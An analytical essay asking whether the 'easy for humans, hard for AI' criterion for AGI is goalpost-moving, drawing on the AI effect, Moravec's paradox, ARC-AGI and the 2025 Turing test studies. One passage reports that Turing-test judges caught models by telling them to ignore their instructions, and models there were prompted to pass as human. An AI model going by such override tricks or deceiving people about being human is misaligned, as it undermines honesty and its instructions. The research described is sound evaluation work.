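# Is the easy-for-humans criterion for AGI goalpost-moving? The AI effect and the Turing test

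## The AI effect, Moravec's paradox and the easy-for-humans criterion

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI with the general range of human cognitive ability, and researchers have no agreed way of recognising it. In December 2024, François Chollet wrote in ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* that people will know AGI has arrived when "creating tasks that are easy for regular humans but hard for AI" has become "simply impossible". Critics see this easy-for-humans criterion as goalpost-moving. They think its supporters change the standard for success after a machine has met it, to deny the success.

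Chollet created Keras, a software library for deep learning, worked at Google for nine years, and co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit that runs the ARC-AGI tests. A puzzle in the original test shows a few pairs of small coloured grids that follow one hidden rule. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

Much of the suspicion comes from the proposal's timing, which to an unsympathetic reader looks like the familiar pattern of replacing a test once a machine passes it. OpenAI's model o3 had just scored 75.7% on the first ARC-AGI test, and 87.5% with far more computing power, while the company's earlier GPT-4o had scored 5%. Chollet called this a genuine breakthrough but, in the same post, denied that o3 was AGI, noting that it still failed some very easy puzzles. He added that ARC-AGI was "not an acid test" for AGI. Early trials, he said, suggested that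 o3 might score below 30% on a second version, in development since 2022, while a smart person with no training would still score over 95%.

Chollet's defence depends on distinguishing a criterion, which is the standard for calling something AGI, from a test, which is one instrument for checking whether a system meets that standard. People can replace a test without changing the criterion. On this view, o3 passed a test but did not meet the criterion, because people could still write puzzles that were easy for humans but hard for AI.

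The criterion has more than one wording. ARC Prize (2025) describes a gap between what is easy for humans and what is hard for AI, and says AGI arrives when the gap is zero. Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, gives what he calls an "observational definition" in Scientific American's *AI's Achilles Heel*, where AGI arrives when nobody can any longer come up with "problems that humans can do and AI cannot". But "humans can do" covers much more than "easy for regular humans", since some humans can prove hard theorems. The foundation's practice falls between the two wordings. ARC Prize reported that each evaluation puzzle in the second version of ARC-AGI had been solved by at least two testers within two attempts, but that the average score on its human panel was 60%. People can solve these puzzles without training, but calling them "easy" is an overstatement.

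The foundation also has another definition, which doesn't mention a search for tasks. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* defines AGI as a system that can match the learning efficiency of humans. Presumably the foundation treats the observational definition as the outward sign of this efficiency. But ARC Prize concedes that brute-force search could eventually solve ARC-AGI given unlimited time and resources, and denies that this would be true intelligence. A system that used enormous resources to solve every easy task would therefore satisfy Chollet's sentence of December 2024 but fail the learning-efficiency definition. Whether the goalposts have moved depends on which definition one starts from.

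### The AI effect

The AI effect is the tendency to stop counting an ability as intelligence once a machine has it. The historian Pamela McCorduck gave the best-known description in *Machines Who Think*, writing that every time somebody got a computer to play good checkers or solve some simple informal problem, "there was a chorus of critics to say, 'that's not thinking'". The roboticist Rodney Brooks said in 2002 that once people understand how a system works, they regard it as just computation. Because Brooks attributes the effect to understanding the machine rather than to its success, his account suggests that a machine whose workings stayed obscure might be considered intelligent for longer.

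*Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) lists arithmetic, memory capacity, chess and theorem proving as indicators of human intelligence that people stopped using after machines outperformed them. The case of chess is particularly well documented.

In 1973 Allen Newell, a psychologist and pioneer of computer science, listed what chess demands of a human player: planning, evaluation, means-ends analysis (working out which steps would close the distance to a goal) and several varieties of learning. Many researchers assumed that a program would need the same abilities to beat the best humans. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter made the assumption explicit in 1979, in a passage of *Gödel, Escher, Bach* that Ernest Davis's *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* quotes. Hofstadter speculated that no program that only played chess would ever beat everyone. The programs that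 managed it would be "programs of general intelligence", and might get bored with chess and ask to talk about poetry. (Davis recalls finding this far-fetched even in 1979, so the view was never universal.)

On 10 February 1996 IBM's computer Deep Blue won a game against the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Kasparov wrote in Time's *The Day That I Sensed a New Kind of Intelligence* that he first glimpsed artificial intelligence when the machine offered him a pawn, "a wonderful and extremely human move". Hofstadter drew the opposite lesson in remarks that The Spokesman-Review printed that month: "I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't." Kasparov won that match but lost the rematch in May 1997. The computer scientist Drew McDermott had told students a year earlier that computers would need many more years to challenge the best humans. McDermott (1997), in *How Intelligent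 is Deep Blue?*, noted that many people were now "rushing to assure us that Deep Blue is not actually intelligent".

This history may reflect a bias against machines. On this reading, people want to keep intelligence for themselves, so they raise the standard whenever a machine meets it. The revisions fit this reading because they come after a machine succeeds and count against it. Brooks's version fits too, because having a mechanism is a poor reason to deny that something is intelligent, given that brains presumably have mechanisms as well.

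The other reading is that people discovered something about the task. They had believed that chess needs general intelligence, and they dropped that belief when a machine won without it. *AI Evaluation* (2014) describes the AI effect this way, as the tendency for a task to stop counting as an AI problem once machines have solved it "without full-fledged intelligence". This seems right for chess. If chess did need general intelligence, a champion program would be good at other things too, but Deep Blue was good only at chess. However, people can offer this reading after every success, including one that did take general intelligence.

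Chollet (2019) takes the side of discovery in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, the paper that introduced ARC. He argues that McCorduck's complaint confuses the process of intelligence with its products. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have used some general ability to learn it, which makes their skill good evidence of intelligence. A program doesn't need that ability, because its developers can write the skill in by hand or train the program on unlimited examples. As an extreme case, Chollet describes a lookup table that matches each new situation to the nearest stored one. With a dense enough sample of situations, such a table could "solve" any video game with almost no ability to generalise. His real example is OpenAI Five, which beat top players of the video game Dota 2 after 45,000 years' worth of play. Within days of its public release, players below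 champion level had found strategies that reliably beat it.

Chollet concludes from this that being good at a task never proves intelligence, unless the task is acquiring new skills across a broad range. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns prior knowledge and experience into skill at tasks that are new to it.

If developers can engineer skill at any task they know about, no fixed test stays useful. This helps Chollet, who wrote in 2019 that such a benchmark needs a constant supply of substantially new tasks and that he intended to keep adding them. His plan to replace the puzzles came before any machine had succeeded at them. But the same argument ought to worry him, because it lets a critic dismiss any result by saying that the developers engineered the skill. That reply is only an excuse without evidence about the particular system, such as how much practice it had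 and how it does on tasks its developers never saw.

People also make the opposite mistake of crediting a simple program with understanding it lacks. This is called the ELIZA effect, after a 1966 chatbot that mostly rephrased users' statements as questions. Chollet distrusts the Turing test, which a language model passed in 2025, partly because it leaves measurement to human judges who have no clear definition of what they are judging.

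### Moravec's paradox

The AI effect is a reason to distrust tests built on tasks people find hard, and Moravec's paradox is the usual reason for thinking that tasks people find easy would make better tests. The roboticist Hans Moravec described the paradox in his 1988 book *Mind Children*, writing that it is comparatively easy to get a computer to "adult level performance on intelligence tests or playing checkers" but difficult or impossible to give it a one-year-old's perception and mobility. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, gives a clearer pair of examples. People struggle to multiply ten-digit numbers in their heads but can easily draw a box around each cat in a photograph. Computers could do the multiplication in the 1950s but didn't match people at marking the cats until the 2010s.

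Moravec explained the pattern by evolution, roughly as follows:

- Natural selection has had hundreds of millions of years to refine seeing and moving, and perhaps less than 100,000 to work on abstract thought.
- The old skills run without conscious effort, so people do not notice how much machinery they use.
- An engineer who wants to copy an old skill has to rebuild all that machinery. Abstract thought has much less of it, and seems difficult only because people are bad at it.

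If this is right, how hard a task feels to a person is a poor guide to what a machine needs in order to do it. An expert-level exam can seem to require the highest intelligence and still have a shortcut, as chess did. A task that any adult can do at sight is likely to draw on something general that nobody has managed to write down. A machine that fails such a task lacks something ordinary people have, and a lack of specialist knowledge can't explain the failure. ARC Prize gives a version of this reasoning for its design principle, "Easy for Humans, Hard for AI", and contrasts its puzzles with benchmarks that need PhD-level knowledge. Passing one easy task is much weaker evidence that a machine has the general ability, since it may have found a shortcut to that task too. The criterion therefore refers to all such tasks rather than any list of them.

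ARC is an unusual example of Moravec's paradox. Moravec counted intelligence tests among the things that come easily to computers, and Chollet deliberately kept ARC close to the format of an intelligence test. But the puzzles require no language or schooling, only what psychologists call core knowledge: that objects hold together and persist, that things affect each other on contact, how to count to about ten, and some basic geometry. Humans have this knowledge from birth or acquire it very early. In that sense, ARC puzzles combine reasoning with the evolutionarily old abilities behind Moravec's paradox.

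The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan thinks the paradox is false. In January 2026, in AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, he pointed out that nobody has ever tested it. A proper test would take a sample of all tasks and plot how hard each one is for people against how hard it is for AI. Researchers have looked only at tasks that are easy for one and hard for the other. Many tasks are easy for both, such as playing tic-tac-toe or measuring the brightness of an image, and programmers solve them daily without remark. Many are also hard for both, such as predicting stock prices or reading undeciphered scripts, and few serious researchers spend time on them. Leaving out those two groups produces a strong negative correlation, whatever the pattern across all tasks. Narayanan concludes that the paradox reflects what AI researchers find worth working on. He also doubts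 the evolutionary explanation, because abstract reasoning may depend on the abilities that evolved before it. He notes that computer vision was a standard example of the paradox until deep learning transformed the field around 2012 and people stopped mentioning it.

This is a good objection to Moravec's paradox as a law, and it rules out using the paradox to forecast which abilities machines will gain next. It is a weaker objection to the easy-for-humans criterion, which doesn't require a correlation between human ease and AI difficulty. The criterion requires only that some tasks are easy for people and hard for AI, which a single example can show. But the way tasks are selected limits what a low score can mean. ARC Prize built the second ARC-AGI test partly by studying where AI reasoning systems went wrong, and removed puzzles that brute-force search had solved. A low score on puzzles chosen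 this way shows that a gap exists, but not how large it is. A machine could perform at the human level on nearly everything ordinary people do and still fail a test made up of the remaining tasks.

### Three questions about a replaced test

Neither the AI effect nor Moravec's paradox can settle whether a particular new test is fair. Three questions about the record can help, and chess illustrates them.

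*Was the standard stated before the success?* A standard that someone wrote down beforehand cannot have been invented to deny the success. Many of the people who said in 1997 that chess does not need intelligence would have struggled to point to an earlier statement of that view, though Davis at least remembers having doubts. Chollet's case is mixed. His sentence about AGI appears in the same post that reports o3's result, which counts against him. But the idea that people should be able to solve the tasks without practice goes back to the 2019 paper, and *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) still describes the puzzles as hard for AI systems "yet easy for humans".

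Another question is whether the new test measures the same thing as the old one. For someone who gave up on chess as a test after 1997, a harder board game would have measured the same kind of skill again, while conversation about poetry would have measured something different, even if it was a better test. The label "easy for humans" doesn't settle the question, because two tests can both fit it and draw on quite different abilities.

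Whether the charge of goalpost-moving is fair depends partly on whether the people who held the criterion had said that a pass would count. Hofstadter more or less had. In 1979 he expected that any program able to beat everyone at chess would be generally intelligent. When the machine started winning, he gave up chess as a sign of thought and did not credit Deep Blue with thinking. He moved the goalpost if the 1979 passage was a standard for intelligence, but made an honest correction if it was a prediction about chess. He at least said openly that he had been wrong. People who never say that a pass would count cannot face the same charge, but a test that no one has agreed to be bound by can only show that a machine falls short of general intelligence, not that it has reached it.

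## How the Turing test was passed and set aside

In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed replacing the question "can machines think?" with an imitation game, and offered success in the game as a "criterion for 'thinking'". He thus came close to saying in advance what passing would mean. Language models first won a standard version of the game in experiments made public in March 2025. By then many researchers no longer regarded it as a test of intelligence, so the Turing test is an obvious place to look for goalpost-moving.

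### Turing's game and its easier version

In Turing's imitation game, an interrogator exchanges written messages with a man and a woman in another room and has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would "decide wrongly as often" if a machine took the man's place. *The Imitation Game According To Turing* (Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues, 2025) takes this as the scoring rule, under which a machine passes if interrogators do no better in the game between machine and human than in the game between man and woman.

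Turing also made a prediction that people often mistake for the rule. He thought that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026) describes this figure as a forecast about machines around the year 2000, separate from the criterion. The difference matters, because a machine could fulfil the forecast by fooling three interrogators in ten. In 2014 the University of Reading relied on the forecast when it announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman, which posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, had passed. (In 1952 Turing guessed that a real pass would take "at least 100 years", which now looks about a quarter of a century too long.)

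Turing's 1952 remarks also described a version in which a jury questions a single contestant, who may be a person or a computer. This two-party form is easier for the machine than the three-party test, in which a judge talks to a human and a machine at the same time and must say which is the human. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, point out that the three-party form lets the judge compare the machine with a real person instead of an imagined one. The judge also knows that exactly one of the two is human, so he or she can't mistakenly call both human.

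In an earlier two-party study by the same researchers, according to Temtsin and colleagues, judges took GPT-4 for a human 54% of the time and real humans for human 67% of the time. The study's researchers still counted GPT-4's result as a pass. When other researchers gave older language models three-party tests, judges identified them as machines more than 90% of the time.

### The 2025 experiments

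At the University of California San Diego, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran the same randomised experiment on 126 psychology undergraduates and on 158 people from Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. They preregistered both runs, putting their hypotheses on record beforehand. The Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences (PNAS) published an extended version of their work in May 2026.

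Each person played eight rounds, four as judge and four as the human contestant. The judge saw two chat windows side by side and had up to five minutes to decide which one connected to the human. Games were short, with a median of eight messages.

The machines were OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, and the 1960s chatbot ELIZA. GPT-4.5 and LLaMa were each tested with two prompts. The basic prompt told the model that it was in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that it was human, and gave background such as recent news. The persona prompt also told it to play a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen had chosen this persona after trying five prompts and seven models.

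A system's win rate is the share of its games in which the judge picked it as the human:

| System | Undergraduates | Prolific | Both groups |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.5, persona prompt | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona prompt | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, basic prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, basic prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, basic prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% |

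Judges who could not tell the human from the machine would pick the machine as the human half the time, so 50% is the passing mark. Careless judges would also produce 50%, so Jones and Bergen included ELIZA as a check. Judges correctly identified it as the machine far more often than chance would predict.

Since every game had one human and one machine, GPT-4.5's 73% means that judges picked the real person only 27% of the time. Judges couldn't see which contestant was human, so they could only compare each one with their idea of how people and machines behave. GPT-4.5 fitted the idea of a person better than most of the actual people did. Strictly speaking, a rate so far above 50% also means that the two were distinguishable, because a judge who reversed every verdict would have been right 73% of the time. Jones and Bergen reply that some people would also beat other people at this game.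 They add that the human contestants might have matched the model if someone had told them to play an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang.

Turing had expected interrogators to ask about subjects such as chess, mathematics and poetry. These judges made small talk in 61% of games and probed opinions, feelings or humour in 50%, but tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. The reasons they gave most often for their verdicts were writing style and the flow of the conversation. They were most accurate when they typed something bizarre or used a standard trick for breaking a model's instructions, such as telling it to ignore them, but few judges did either. Verdicts also tended to be right when the judge picked a contestant as the human because it didn't know something. Several judges picked ELIZA because it seemed too rude or sarcastic to be an AI.

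### Objections to the result

The PNAS version added a third experiment to address the concern that five minutes was too short. Another 205 people from Prolific played 396 games, each lasting a full 15 minutes, with a median of 22 messages per game. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so Jones and Bergen used GPT-5 with the same persona. Although the judges had three times as long, GPT-5 still won 59% of its games and LLaMa 56%, while ELIZA won 17%.

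Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, ran even longer games in Finland, using a three-party test in Finnish with ChatGPT 5.2. They predicted in their preregistration that the model would fail, since it had presumably seen much less Finnish than English. But in 36 games of 30 to 100 minutes, 17 final verdicts were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. Judges who relied on language did worst, often because they took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human author.

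This is weaker evidence about long conversations than the length of the games suggests, because participants were judging one game while answering questions in another, and the median judge asked only five questions. The sample is also small. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that it can't rule out judges being right about two-thirds of the time. No participant in these studies talked with a model for several hours.

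The persona prompt is a more serious worry. The same model went from 36% to 73% when told what sort of person to be. Jones and Bergen answer that every AI system needs instructions, that a model with no prompt would fail trivially by admitting to being an AI, and that developers could train the persona in. This seems to be a sound defence of the claim that the machine passed, but it gives less support to the claim that passing shows intelligence, because the persona added nothing to what GPT-4.5 knew or how well it could reason. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen concedes that the models could appear human but were not as good at working out "what it would take to appear human-like".

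The Finnish experiment partly closes that gap. Segersven and Henttonen gave ChatGPT 5.2 the same game description that human players received and had it write the role prompt. They used that prompt in every game, adding only an instruction to match the length of the human's answers.

Turing said in 1952 that the interrogator "should not be expert" about machines, so using lay judges follows his rules. Jones and Bergen found no consistent link between judges' accuracy and their knowledge of language models or use of chatbots, although they did not recruit specialists.

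Some evidence suggests that a better judge would detect machines more reliably than people do. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, showed people pairs of written answers to questions about short stories, one by a person and one by a GPT model. People spotted GPT-5's answers less reliably than GPT-4's, though still above chance. GPT-5 was a much better judge than people, and a simple statistical model using features such as typos and punctuation could separate human answers from GPT-5's with about 92% accuracy. The study used set answers rather than live chats, but it suggests that a machine can pass while leaving plenty of clues that people fail to use.

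The last complaint is that nobody has followed Turing's rules. Temtsin and colleagues tried to, using GPT-4-Turbo. They set no time limit, and the average game took about 14 minutes. Of their 37 interrogators, 36 identified the machine. In the 37 games they ran between a man and a woman, the benchmark Turing had described, only 43% of interrogators chose correctly, so the model failed badly by his standard.

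This result is hard to compare with Jones and Bergen's because so much differed between the two studies. GPT-4-Turbo is an older model, and its prompt told it to answer in formal language, almost the opposite of the slangy persona that worked in California. The lack of a time limit probably doesn't explain the gap, because the length of a game had no significant effect on whether interrogators were right, and later models passed in 15-minute games. The stricter study supports the looser one's scoring rule. Interrogators in the man-woman game did about as well as chance, and Temtsin and colleagues conclude that a 50% benchmark is an acceptable substitute for running it. Their experiment is good evidence that GPT-4-Turbo with that prompt could not pass in early 2025, but it provides little evidence about later models.

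### The Kurzweil–Kapor bet

One much harder version of the Turing test has had fixed rules since April 2002. The rules govern a bet the futurist Ray Kurzweil made with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass by the end of 2029. *Bet 1* (2002) gives the stakes as $20,000, which will go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to Kurzweil's own foundation if Kurzweil wins.

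*A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002) sets out the procedure. Three judges each interview four candidates, one computer and three humans, by text for two hours apiece. That makes 24 hours of questioning, and none of the candidates has to tell the truth about their history. To pass, the computer must meet two conditions:

- At least two of the three judges must call it human.
- The judges also rank the candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the three people.

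A committee of three picks the judges, with one member from each side and one neutral member. The rules do not bar experts from judging. Kapor and Kurzweil can amend the rules, but only if they find them inconsistent, unfair, impossible to carry out, or contrary to Turing's aim of detecting human-level intelligence. The last ground leaves some room for argument, but as long as Kurzweil is available, Kapor could not use it without his agreement.

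No experiment so far has come close to meeting these conditions, and the bet has three years left. In *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, Barnett (2020) asked forecasters on the website Metaculus whether a machine would pass in time. The 525 who answered put the chance at 85%.

Kurzweil could have claimed an early victory when the chatbot Eugene Goostman made headlines in June 2014. *Ray Kurzweil and others say Turing test not passed* reported that he was among those who denied it had passed. He stood to gain from a pass and had published stricter rules twelve years earlier, so nobody could reasonably accuse him of inventing them to fail the chatbot.

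### Who changed their mind?

Many of the best-known critics rejected the test decades before any machine passed it. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese but answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook, and argued that convincing answers don't prove understanding. A year later the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that passes by looking up stored replies to every possible conversation. Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford called the test harmful in the title of a 1995 paper. Jones and Bergen credit them with pointing out that a pass means confirming there is no difference between machine and human, which is awkward to establish statistically.

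Chollet made his complaint about the test's human judges in 2019. The investor Marc Andreessen wrote during the Goostman affair that the test "has always been malformed" because people are too easy to trick.

These critics may be wrong. Segersven and Henttonen think the charge of surface mimicry, which they trace to Searle and Block, underestimates how much competence fluent conversation takes. But the critics could deny in 2025 that GPT-4.5 was intelligent without moving the goalposts, because they had never accepted that passing the Turing test would show intelligence.

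It is much harder to find someone who accepted the test and then dropped it because a machine had passed. Several people called for a replacement after the pass. A New Year letter, *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), proposed a "Turing-AGI Test" because the traditional one cannot reliably detect AGI, and The Skeptic published *The Turing test is no longer fit for purpose* (2026) in September. The timing looks suspicious, but showing that these people moved the goalposts would require an earlier statement in which they endorsed the test. CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), a notice from a Cambridge research centre about an article in Science, reports that researchers had largely abandoned the test as a formal benchmark "years ago".

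The clearest documented change of a standard comes from the Loebner Prize, an annual chatbot contest that began in 1991 and initially offered $100,000 for passing a two-party Turing test. The organisers later reserved that money for a "Total Turing Test", which requires a robot body. According to Temtsin and colleagues, they did this partly because some chatbots were making considerable progress without showing any capacity for thought. No chatbot had won the money, so the organisers were not moving the goalposts in the strict sense of denying a success that had already happened, but they did raise a published standard because machines were getting closer to it.

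Bergen's own position is the nearest thing to a revision after the pass. In the university's announcement he said that seeing machines pass, and seeing how they do it, "forces us to rethink what it measures", which he increasingly takes to be humanlikeness. This resembles Hofstadter's change of mind about chess, but it has better evidence behind it. ELIZA's hand-written rules did as well as GPT-4o with the basic prompt, and GPT-4.5's score doubled when it changed its manner. A good measure of intelligence should not behave like that. (A defender of Turing could answer that he never meant the test to rank machines that fail it.)

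Some people still accept Turing's original criterion. In *Has AI Succeeded?*, Rapaport (2026) distinguishes three groups: those who think that language models have passed the test and infer that they show signs of intelligence, those who accept that the models have passed but deny that they are intelligent, and those who deny that they have passed.

The accusation of goalpost-moving is more plausible against the field as a whole than against any of these individuals. For decades the Turing test was famous as the threshold for machine intelligence, and the sceptics' view became much more prominent after machines passed it. To an outsider this looks like goalpost-moving, even if no individual has changed their view.

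The judges' criteria have changed too. Turing required a machine to pass for a person but let the interrogator choose the questions. In 1950, skill at mathematics or chess might have persuaded an interrogator that a contestant was human. Jones and Bergen suggest that people now look to social behaviour instead, because computers have become so good at such tasks. Some of their judges treated ignorance as a sign of humanity. This is an example of the AI effect within the test itself. It also means that a pass may not last, since judges who learn how machines talk could start identifying models that would have fooled them in 2025.

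## Can a search for tasks that AI fails ever end? The arguments on both sides

A Turing test ends when the judge gives a verdict, but the easy-for-humans criterion has no set endpoint because someone can always propose another task. Critics conclude that its supporters could deny forever that AGI has been achieved. Whether this criticism is fair depends on exactly what the criterion claims.

### The criterion as a universal claim

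For an AI system S and a date t, the criterion is:

> S is AGI at t if and only if nobody can devise a task that ordinary humans find easy and that S fails at t.

In symbols, with D(t) as the set of tasks that people can devise at t:

> AGI(S, t) ⇔ ¬∃x ∈ D(t) [Easy(x) ∧ Fails(S, x, t)]

In other words, S succeeds at every easy task that anyone can come up with. The formula refers to a single system, whereas Chollet wrote only "hard for AI". This matters because one program might solve every easy puzzle while another played every easy game. No easy task would then be hard for AI as a whole, but neither program would be general.

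One failed task refutes a claim of this form, but no finite number of successes proves it. Lukas Donkers, a game developer who worked on the third ARC-AGI test, makes the same point in Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI*. He says mastering the test would not show that a system is AGI, but while the test remains unsolved "you can be very confident that we don't have AGI".

Greg Kamradt told the same outlet that ARC Prize makes "a falsifiable claim" that AGI has not arrived, because humans can solve these problems and AI cannot. Strictly speaking, the falsifiable claims are that AI cannot solve these particular problems and that some system *is* AGI. No number of successes can refute the claim that a system is *not* AGI, because the system might still fail a task that nobody has tried yet. This makes the charge of goalpost-moving plausible.

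Much also depends on what "devise" means. If it covers every task that could exist, whether or not anyone thinks of it, nobody could ever know that a system had met the criterion. If it covers only tasks that people can actually come up with, others can watch people try and fail to find one that the system can't do, but the verdict then depends on human ingenuity. A machine could become AGI because its testers had run out of ideas, and stop being AGI when somebody thought of a new task that it failed.

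### When can the search stop?

Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind who helped popularise the term AGI, chose the practical reading in October 2023, more than a year before Chollet's post. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, he accepted that there might always be something people can do and the machine can't, but said that "if you can't find it with some effort", the machine is for all practical purposes an AGI.

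Legg turned this into a procedure in Google DeepMind's *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025). The system must first at least match typical human performance on every task in a large set of cognitive tasks for which that performance is known. A team, which may look inside the system, then gets "a month or two" to find a cognitive task that people can typically do and the system can't. If the team finds one, the system is not AGI. If it finds none after a few months, Legg would say that AGI has arrived.

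This is a good answer to the complaint that there is no stopping rule. A team's failure to find a task can be observed, and Legg proposed using it as the stopping rule before he thought any system was ready. He doesn't say exactly how long the team should look. Any exact limit would be arbitrary, but it would still work if everyone knew it beforehand.

It is less clear how much a search would prove if it found no failures. Suppose testers draw 300 tasks at random from a list of every task that ordinary people find easy, and the AI passes them all. If the AI's true failure rate on the list is p, the chance of 300 straight passes is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which drops to 5% when p is about 1%. The testers can then say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. (The usual shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of tasks.) With 3,000 tasks the bound would be 0.1%, but only testing the whole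 list would bring it to zero. If the list had a million tasks, a perfect score on 300 of them would be compatible with nearly 10,000 failures.

Nobody has such a list, and Legg told Patel that testers will never have a complete set of the things people can do. There is also no neutral way to decide how much each task should count. In his early work, Legg tried to find one by giving simpler tasks more weight, but the measure of simplicity depends on which idealised computer is used as a reference, and no computer is the objectively right choice.

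Gurevich finds a similar problem in Chollet's 2019 paper in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024). Chollet's paper measures how much generalisation a task demands by a ratio of two program lengths. In one programming language the lengths might be 1 and 100, a ratio of 1/100. Another language might add a million to both lengths, which would make the ratio almost 1 and move the same task from one end of the scale to the other. Gurevich allows that researchers could agree on one carefully chosen language. Until they make a choice of this kind, "1% of easy tasks" has no definite meaning.

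Legg's search team would try the tasks it expected the system to fail, using each result to choose the next, rather than draw tasks at random. Suppose a system fails only one easy task in 10,000, and all its failures involve counting the lines that meet at a point in a diagram. A random sample of 300 tasks would include a failure about 3% of the time, while a searcher who suspected a weakness in counting might find one in minutes. So a failure found by searching reveals almost nothing about the failure rate. A search that finds no failures doesn't give a failure rate either, but it can be better evidence that no gap exists than a random sample would be, if the searchers are skilled and do not all overlook the same kind of task.

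### Which tasks count?

The next objection is that searchers choose tasks *because* AI fails them, and such a search would find a gap between any two minds that differ at all. In the 2026 Nature comment *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argue that general intelligence does not require every ability. Erika Johnson, who described their argument for UC San Diego, mentions the octopus, which can control its eight arms independently. We can readily think of tasks that are easy for an octopus and impossible for a person, yet nobody infers that people lack general intelligence.

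Defenders of the criterion can reply that calling an AI general is a universal claim, so one counterexample refutes it, however people find it. Mathematicians who doubt a conjecture look for counterexamples where it seems weakest, and nobody calls this unfair. The reply works as long as the question is whether a gap between AI and humans exists, not how large it is.

gus1365199, in *Summits and Goalposts*, offers another defence, based on the philosopher Imre Lakatos. When observations contradict a theory, its supporters can patch it in ways that merely absorb the trouble, as Ptolemy's followers did by adding epicycles. Or they can make a revision that predicts something new, as astronomers did when they explained oddities in the orbit of Uranus by an unseen planet and then found Neptune. For gus1365199 the ARC-AGI tests belong with Neptune, because each comes with a positive account of the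 abilities that AI still lacks, such as exploring and setting goals.

The comparison makes the tests look somewhat better than they are. The astronomers could have pointed a telescope at the right place and seen nothing, whereas people who pick tasks that current systems fail already know how those systems will score. Their real prediction is that the systems fail because they lack a general ability. If so, a system that learned to pass the test should also improve at other unfamiliar tasks. If it improved only at the test, that explanation would be wrong.

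The octopus example also raises the question of why human tasks should have special status. Critics complain that the criterion ignores everything AI can do and people can't. In passages quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, Chen and colleagues say that language models already "exceed what we demand of humans", since we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence. Legg hears a simpler version of this argument from people outside the industry, who ask how a machine that speaks more languages than they do could lack human intelligence.

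Kamradt answers in Scientific American that he already knows AI is better than he is at many things, but that it lacks a human's power to generalise. In his talk *Measuring AGI*, he excludes tasks beyond human ability from his benchmark. The disputed claim is that a machine covers the range of human abilities, and strengths outside that range can't fill a gap inside it. Chen and colleagues accept this in an easy case, since they agree that a pocket calculator lacks general intelligence despite its superhuman arithmetic.

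Legg uses the human range because a definition of AGI needs some standard. Human intelligence exists and has transformed the world, and a machine that matched it would transform the economy. This seems a reasonable choice, but a system that isn't AGI by this standard isn't necessarily weak or harmless, since it could still outperform people at most paid work.

### Who decides?

Somebody has to judge what counts as easy and when people have searched enough. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, argues that phrases like "better than the average human" leave unstated which humans, which tasks, and how much access and effort each side gets. These choices largely determine the verdict. Aguilera Briones would therefore ask who wrote any given definition, who gains from it, who certifies the result, whether outsiders can check it, and who may revise the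 definition.

ARC Prize does badly on some of these questions. The foundation promotes the criterion, writes the tasks, recruits the human testers and reports the scores. Because it makes tests, it also has some interest in tests remaining necessary. AI companies have a stronger opposing interest. *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* says that businesses which promise AGI within a few quarters usually justify this by setting a much lower bar.

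Even Legg has been accused of lowering the bar. In *No, Virginia, AGI is not imminent*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected to Legg's definition of AGI as outperforming the typical person at nearly every mental task that people can usually manage. Marcus called this a subtle redefinition that "dramatically moves the goal posts" from what the two had publicly discussed the year before. Legg has at least kept his wording stable, speaking of what people can "typically do" both to Patel in 2023 and on his company's podcast in 2025.

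The usual reply is that human testing can be fixed in advance. Kamradt told Push to Talk that developers of the third ARC-AGI test gave each game to outside players who had never seen it, and reworked any game the players could not beat. The players' results, rather than the designers' judgment, therefore determine whether people can do a task. But the foundation still chooses the pass mark, and a task that some people can complete is not necessarily easy. Testing people also doesn't determine when to stop searching for tasks that AI fails.

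Both sides could agree on a stopping rule if they wrote down the following before the search began:

- *The system.* One frozen version, along with the software around it, so that developers can't patch each failure as it appears.
- *What "easy" means.* For example, nine in ten randomly recruited adults solve the task within ten minutes, without training.
- *The searchers.* People who doubt the system choose some of them, and every searcher earns a bonus for each confirmed failure.
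- *The budget.* A number of months, or an amount of money.
- *The number of failures that would count.*

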